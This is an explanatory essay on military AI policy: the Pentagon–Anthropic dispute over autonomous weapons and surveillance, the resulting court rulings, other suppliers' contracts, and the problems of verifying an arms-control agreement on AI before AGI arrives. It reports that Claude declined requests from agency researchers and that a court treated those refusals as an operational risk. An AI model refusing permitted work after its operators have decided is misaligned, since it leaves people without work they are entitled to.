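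President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes his demand for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This requires AI systems to obey their commanders, but commanders could still give them a great deal of freedom.

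Trump also barred unlawful surveillance of Americans. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties "lip service".

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which will build autonomous systems and supply them to the whole military (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Two months later its planners set near-term deadlines for getting it running (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the command succeeds, the same few officials will have many more weapons to review. They will also have to decide which weapons count as autonomous, because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons"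 means, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

### China, Russia, Israel and the European Union

China, Russia and Israel have no known public equivalent of the American directive. China published a position paper on military AI in 2021, but it addressed other governments and did not explain how Chinese officers approve an autonomous weapon. In 2023 Russia gave the Geneva talks an outline of its defence ministry's policy on weapons that use AI. The policy keeps people responsible for how the weapons are used, but the outline contains little on procedure. Israel's army has explained its rules mostly in reply to press reports, such as those about Lavender. Outsiders can't tell whether these countries' rules are looser than the American ones or only more secret.

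The European Union has a detailed AI law, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) points out that a European company that refuses a military use could therefore rely only on its contract. The law of war and each member state's own rules still apply.

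### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes of their models. Over the following winter, the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused two of them: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

On weapons, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough and that people should make the final decision to use force. He also objected that the law permits too much surveillance. Agencies can lawfully buy Americans' location data, so a promise to obey the law would not have ruled out the surveillance he wanted to prevent.

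Anthropic allowed many other national security uses of Claude. In a February statement, Amodei said these already included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and he supported lawful spying on foreign targets. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of the dispute, cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Claude was also part of Maven during the Iran campaign.

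Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes much wider restrictions. In a November interview with CNBC, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". The first claim is hard to reconcile with Claude's use in Maven, although Anthropic may have granted the military exceptions to its general terms. Michael argues more broadly that the Pentagon's suppliers include weapons makers, so a tool they can't use for their work is a risk to the department.

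Hegseth insisted that Anthropic allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Michael is also the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. Under Hegseth's terms, the Pentagon would decide whether such a weapon was acceptable, and the supplier would have to accept that decision.

When the talks failed, Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label goes further than ending a contract, because it lets the Pentagon make its other contractors remove Claude from their work for the department.

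### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately and won one of the cases. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
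|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish the company for its public statements | Because it refused a contract term |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation remains in force |

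The Washington judges accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that people would die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. They relied partly on evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach the company's terms.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government had also abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the court also found that the Pentagon had skipped procedures it owed Anthropic before the designation, but treated this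 as harmless error. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not decided by 20 November.

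The ruling could affect companies that have never had a dispute with the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could now exclude domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Developers train most commercial models to refuse some requests, and the court treated Claude's refusals as evidence of risk. This complicates Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposal that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, because a government could call that training a security risk too.

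### What other suppliers accepted

In March, OpenAI announced an agreement to replace Claude with its own models in classified settings, and said it had secured similar assurances. But the contract language it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that later revisions to those rules would not loosen this limit, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. However, the 2023 directive already allows autonomous weapons after review, so OpenAI's clause rules out much less than Anthropic's refusal did.

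On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX for its classified networks. According to an anonymous source cited in an Associated Press report carried by Newsmax, a clause in one company's agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and requires uses consistent with constitutional rights. If the source is right, the Pentagon accepted wording close to what Anthropic had wanted. But "oversight" could mean approving each strike or just watching a screen, and the report doesn't specify who would decide which it means.

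Google's place on the list shows how much its policy has changed since it left Project Maven. In 2018, after that dispute, it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025, when two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security. No law prevented Google from dropping its pledge or prevents other companies from doing the same.

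The Pentagon has also sought models that refuse requests less often. The Intercept sued for contract records under the Freedom of Information Act and received an expanded version of OpenAI's contract that included a request for "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the document an early draft and said it had rejected the language and the Pentagon had removed it.

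The records don't clearly support that explanation. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI may still be right, since two drafts can share a number. Either way, the Pentagon asked for the clause.

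### How far a supplier can restrain a state

A supplier can delay a military use, but a rich state can usually find another supplier. By 10 September, about six months after the designation, the Pentagon had moved roughly 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Michael. He expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing in November. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts could hardly have afforded to refuse.

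Refusals would matter more if every leading developer held to the same limits. Even then, a state could use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers can't withdraw these models once someone has downloaded them. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama for military use, although Meta's licence prohibited this. Nvidia and Reflection also make open models, which Michael wants as an American alternative to Chinese ones.

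War temporarily gives a supplier more leverage. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran campaign after the talks collapsed, presumably because removing it at once would have disrupted the operation. But this dependence also makes commanders afraid of the supplier. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to use contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they rely on. He also ordered them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy, as far as the law allows.

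The supplier may not know when a customer breaks the terms. Classified networks are built to hide activity from outsiders, so a company may have to rely on the military's word or on employees with security clearances, who can't speak freely. A company can also learn of a breach from journalists. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's services the next month, but according to the Guardian the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

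### Should companies have a say at all?

The best argument against Anthropic's position is that defence policy belongs to elected governments. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, while a company's executives answer mainly to its owners. If a company's judgement is wrong, soldiers could die. If every supplier set its own rules for military use, an army might have to plan an operation around several companies' contracts. Another company could use the same freedom to refuse to support a war that most citizens consider just.

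Anthropic only declined to supply a product for autonomous weapons, though. It didn't claim the power to forbid them, and the Pentagon was free to buy from others, as it soon did. Michael himself says the free market can deal with harms from military AI, but a market restrains nobody if the largest buyer can punish a seller for refusing a sale. Amodei's point about surveillance also weakens the appeal to democracy, because the elected legislature has not explicitly approved the surveillance that AI now makes possible with data agencies buy.

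Congress could settle much of this by writing the limits into law. It could require that a person approve certain attacks, or that agencies get a warrant before analysing Americans' data in bulk, whichever company supplies the model. Each supplier would then have much less reason to negotiate its own terms. The law would also bind later administrations unless Congress repealed it, whereas a president can replace a Pentagon directive without a vote.

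## Could an agreement be checked, and could it come in time?

Governments rarely give up a useful weapon unless they can verify that their rivals have given it up too. Nuclear inspectors have sometimes needed only a fairly simple instrument and very little trust to check compliance with an agreement. Nobody has a comparable instrument for most military AI, and forecasters disagree by decades about how much time remains to build one before AGI.

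### Counting warheads through a closed canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. One of them, the Soviet SS-20, travelled in a canister on a truck. So did the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. Moscow planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that it might hide SS-20s in SS-25 canisters.

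The SS-20 missile carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that passed through the canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured the neutrons around both missiles, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. Inspectors later measured canisters from the outside and compared the results with those readings. If the figures differed by more than 50 percent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened whatever the readings.

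Both sides could watch the same instrument, and a rough neutron count reveals little about a warhead's design. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, notes that this measurement was the treaty's only check on the nuclear components. Each country carried out 60 short-notice inspections in three years, and by the end of May 1991 they had eliminated all the missiles they had declared. Sandia later built neutron detectors for New START, a 2010 treaty, so inspectors could confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.

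Reliable measurements can show whether a country is complying with a treaty, but they can't make it willing to comply. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) records the American finding that Russia later broke the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. New START expired in February 2026.

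### Why software is harder to inspect

Suppose a treaty allows drones that attack a target marked by a pilot and bans drones that search for people. Inspectors visit a base, open a drone and confirm in a test that its software waits for a pilot to mark the target. They record a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The next morning a technician loads a different model through a cable. The drone looks the same, and the inspectors can discover the change only by checking that drone again. The banned model can also be copied onto any number of memory cards. Missiles were easier to verify in this respect, because no technician could have turned an SS-25 into an SS-20 overnight.

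Even an inspector who has the right file may not know what the model will do. Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue that nobody can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The problem is smaller for a simple drone, because inspectors could show it thousands of pictures of soldiers and trucks and see which ones it selects. A language model that advises a general staff could face far more situations than anyone can test.

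### The "dead zone" for arms control

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think the main obstacle is political as well as technical. They ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military versions from its civilian ones, and how widely it has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology has civilian uses but is confined to a niche, so an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

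Military uses of AI are hard to tell apart from civilian ones, and AI is spreading almost everywhere, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". To find out whether a logistics model is also used to plan attacks, an inspector would need to see its code, its training data and how the army uses it. The same information could show a rival how to defeat that army, or give away a company's most valuable secrets. A government may therefore refuse inspections even if it would prefer mutual restraint to a race. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals to regulate general-purpose AI models through a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

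*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives examples that support part of this argument. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed Cold War agreements, so the treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods. But by 1988 American inspectors were visiting Soviet missile bases. How much a government is willing to show depends partly on how much it wants the agreement, so Vaynman and Volpe go too far when they say that AI's barriers hold "regardless of political conditions".

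### A club that labels its weapons

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping AI-enabled weapons recognisable instead of trying to control AI itself. They use rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, while space rockets still stood above ground. Planners made these choices for other reasons, but as a result outsiders could tell the two apart.

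For AI, they suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies. Military models would carry a verifiable watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and produce explanations that a person can follow. Members would audit each other's systems and share military AI only with countries that followed the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports.

A watermark shows that a system is military, but a missing one doesn't show that the system is civilian, because a cheat could leave it out. The rule would still make some breaches easier to prove. If investigators found an unmarked model inside a captured weapon, they could report a violation without working out what the model was for.

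Companies have joined such arrangements when they gained customers, feared exclusion or received government help. The American chemical industry could have lost $600 million a year if it had stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI companies would have a similar reason to join if the Pentagon and other large buyers insisted on certified systems. In 2026, however, the Pentagon demanded contracts that allowed any lawful use and excluded Anthropic for insisting on limits. It also wants to use commercial models soon after their release, which would be harder if military versions needed separate chips and training.

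The United States and China would probably gain most from such a club, since each worries that the other is hiding military work behind civilian research. But China may not trust rules that American companies help to write, and the United States has been moving away from binding limits. Russia has less to lose by staying out, because its drones already use ordinary Nvidia modules that it isn't supposed to have. Ukraine would hesitate to accept any rule that slowed production while it is fighting an invasion.

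Members would also be tempted to cheat. Suppose a state gains 2 points a month by cheating secretly until the others notice, then loses 10 when the agreement collapses. It ends up worse off if the others notice after three months, when it has gained 6, but better off if they take six months, when it has gained 12. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their cartel works only if secret advantages are small and short-lived. They assume that no state gets a decisive lead by reaching AGI first. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that superintelligence could let one state dominate the others, the temptation to cheat would be too great for the cartel to survive.

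### What computing power gives away

Training the most advanced models still takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling that outsiders can look for. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI lacks choke points. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Both claims can be true, because a state needs far fewer chips to run or adapt an existing small model than to train a large new one.

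*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could oversee projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A developer would declare what it had trained, and inspectors would compare the declaration with records from the chips, from devices that tap the data passing between chips, and from power meters. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies would provide separate evidence. Whistleblower programmes could start fairly soon, although they fail if everyone involved stays loyal. Developers could probably get around the technical checks until engineers solve several open problems.

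*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data, to help distinguish training a large model from running an existing one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says periodic inspections of data centres are possible today, but they need many staff and leave gaps between visits. The most demanding audits, which include destructive tests of sample hardware, are not yet feasible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add surprise inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it says makes secret programmes difficult to maintain. That is probably true, but investigators found that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons after the country joined the convention in 2013.

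Inspectors also need to know where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the facilities holding only about three million, or 15 percent of the world total, though it looked only for large sites. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, hidden sites could be smaller and harder to find.

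By comparison, the guidance computer in a self-targeting drone draws around 25 watts, so 400,000 of them would use as much power as one 10-megawatt data centre. Monitoring large data centres would therefore do little about many of the misuses that states already commit or could commit now.

| Activity | Could monitoring of large data centres detect it? |
|---|---|
| Secretly training a very large new model | Probably, if the site is big enough to find |
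| Retraining a small vision model to recognise launchers or people | No, because it needs few chips |
| A drone that selects its own target | No, because the model runs on board |
| Choosing thousands of targets with decision-support software | It could show heavy use of chips, but not what for |
| Hacking or propaganda with a commercial model | Only if the company checks what its customers do |
| Analysing a whole population's messages | It could show heavy use of chips, but not what for |
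| Designing toxic molecules | No, since Urbina's program took under six hours |

This kind of monitoring is much better suited to the race towards AGI. It could give rivals some of the openness that Kreps wants without revealing how each side's army uses the models.

### The research that is still missing

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work with arms-control experts on checks for military systems. Governments would first need to agree on how to define the capabilities they want to ban and whether inspectors may see a model's weights, code, training data or logs. Engineers would have to build monitoring equipment that neither side could tamper with.

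They also propose to test whether limits on computing power would reduce military risks. They hypothesize that extra computing power increases risk more predictably in military AI than in AI generally. Researchers could measure how a model's performance in targeting or strategic planning changes as it gets more computing power. The hypothesis is plausible for planning software but less so for drones, which can be dangerous with a cheap computer.

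Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be harder to verify than biological weapons. They attribute the lack of inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the dual use of biology. They suggest that the time may not be right for limits on military AI and that governments should start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and contact.

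The evidence doesn't fully support the claim that no arms-control agreement could realistically be enforced if armies deployed today's models. Some useful agreements don't require anyone to predict a model's behaviour. For example, two governments can agree to answer the phone after an incident, and each can find out whether the other keeps that promise.

### What states could check now

The table ranks five partial measures from the easiest to check to the hardest.

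| Measure | What a rival could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotlines | Whether somebody answers | Whether the explanation is true |
| Export controls on chips and weapons | Customs records and parts found in wreckage | Resale through other countries |
| Test-and-review standards | Whether a test took place and what it measured | Whether troops use the version that passed |
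| Limits on weapons that target people | The sensors and code of a captured weapon | Weapons that nobody captures |
| Human control of nuclear use | Published doctrine and some procedures | Software in warning and command systems |

Washington and Moscow have tested their hotline every hour since 1963. A similar link for AI incidents might have helped the two imaginary navies whose automated weapons kept returning each other's fire, if officers had used it before the next missile was launched, but it wouldn't stop either navy from deploying those weapons.

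Export controls apply to physical goods, but sellers often lose track of what they have sold, as the Nvidia modules in Russian weapons show. Evidence of this usually appears after somebody has used the weapon.

For test-and-review standards, a state could deposit a sealed fingerprint of each approved software version with a neutral body. If another state captured a drone, investigators could compare its software with the fingerprint. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that armies keep tamper-proof records of each attack, so that an investigator could later check whether a human decided to attack. An army would have to reveal some records after a disputed strike, but it wouldn't have to show inspectors its software routinely.

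*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that after the November conference the ICRC repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would be easier to check than a promise of "control and human judgment", because investigators can look for a class called "person" in a drone's targeting code. But they could read the code from Zaporizhzhia only because nobody had encrypted it, and an army that expected investigators would probably encrypt its code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspections of military factories for new weapons of mass destruction could be ready in two to four years, with political will and secrecy as the main barriers. Finding every workshop that can build a small drone would be much harder.

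No nuclear power is likely to let foreign inspectors examine its launch systems. A promise to keep people in control may hold anyway, because few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. Self-interest is much weaker protection against drones that target people, since an army may see them as a way to save its own soldiers. The lack of good checks is therefore a more serious problem for those drones.

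### How long arms treaties take

| Agreement | Formal talks began | Signed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |
| Blinding-laser protocol | 1994 | Adopted October 1995 | July 1998 | About 4 years |
| Landmine convention | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 2 years 5 months |

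The starting dates are debatable, since diplomats had discussed chemical weapons in Geneva since 1968 and the Red Cross held expert meetings on blinding lasers from 1989. Even so, the table shows that a narrow ban can move much faster than a treaty with an elaborate inspection system.

For years the United States and the Soviet Union argued over the hardest problem in a nuclear test ban, which was how many inspections were needed to detect underground explosions. In July 1963 they and Britain left underground tests out and took less than two weeks to agree on the rest, because each could detect most other tests from a distance. Governments could treat AI the same way, agreeing early on what they can check and negotiating the rest later.

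Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have until 2028 to write an instrument on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that an October draft of the mandate called for 15 days of negotiations a year. The total would be 30 days, the same as the experts had already spent on the subject since 2023. He adds that nine states abstained on the First Committee's October resolution and only five voted against it: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. All of the five except North Korea belong to the convention and can therefore block a treaty there.

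If the parties nevertheless adopted a binding protocol in November 2028, and states ratified it as quickly as they did the laser protocol, it would enter into force around August 2031.

### When AGI might arrive

The 2026 forecasts give very different deadlines, partly because they describe different things.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tracks several milestones, including AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI passes that milestone before the end of 2027, but the scenario is not the group's average estimate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

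In July 2026, volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Weakly general AI means a single system that can pass a conversation test, do well on language and mathematics tests, and learn a particular video game. The general AI system must also answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car, so it needs some control of a robot.

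*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a stricter standard for AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute has warned that its experts seem to be substantially underestimating recent progress.

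Vaynman and Volpe assume that AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most economically valuable work, will arrive in the early to mid-2030s. If they are right, a Geneva protocol could enter into force shortly before then, unless someone vetoes it.

If general AI arrives in August 2028, which is a fast case, the Geneva experts would still be working on their text. A separate treaty that began in January 2027 and moved as fast as the landmine convention would be ready to sign in March 2028, but would enter into force only in mid-2029. The verification technology that Baker and colleagues describe would probably be unfinished, so governments would have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers to check compliance. Leaders could still set up a hotline or expand the pledge on nuclear control within weeks, since neither needs a new treaty. The date would also matter less if it refers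 only to Metaculus's weaker definition, because a system can pass those tests without changing the balance of power.

In a slow case, AGI arrives in 2050. Even if the Geneva talks collapsed in 2028 and states started again in 2029, they would have a treaty in force by 2046 if they took as long as they did over chemical weapons. Engineers would have two decades to develop and test ways of checking chips. But armies will be using cheap self-targeting drones long before AGI arrives. States banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them, and it would be much harder to ban drones that armies had used for twenty years.

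### A treaty outside the consensus forum

States that want binding rules can negotiate them outside a forum where one country can block them. In May 1996 the parties to the same convention tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. At a meeting in Ottawa that October, Canada challenged other governments to return within about a year to sign a ban. Norway later started separate talks on cluster munitions that led to a treaty in 2008 (Antena 3).

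A third route is through the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote within a week. The October vote suggests that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could win a similar majority vote, although some governments that favour negotiations would oppose binding rules. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* presents a new forum, inside or outside the UN, as an alternative to further talks in Geneva or a patchwork of voluntary pledges.

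The countries with the most powerful armies may not join an agreement that is reached quickly. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine convention, but it still helped to end most of the open trade in antipersonnel mines, which shows that a treaty can change behaviour without them. However, fear of a country outside a treaty can lead members to abandon a ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the convention because of the threat from Russia. Al-Monitor (2026) and *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (Burkhalter, 2026) both describe such withdrawals as part of the background to the Geneva talks.

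A treaty on autonomous weapons would face this problem from the start, because the main opponents of binding rules also develop such weapons. It could still bar members from buying autonomous drones that target people, or from letting foreign companies build and test them on their territory. Exporters would have a reason to produce versions that wait for a person to choose the target. But Russia could keep using drones in Ukraine that choose their own targets, so Ukraine would have little reason to join.
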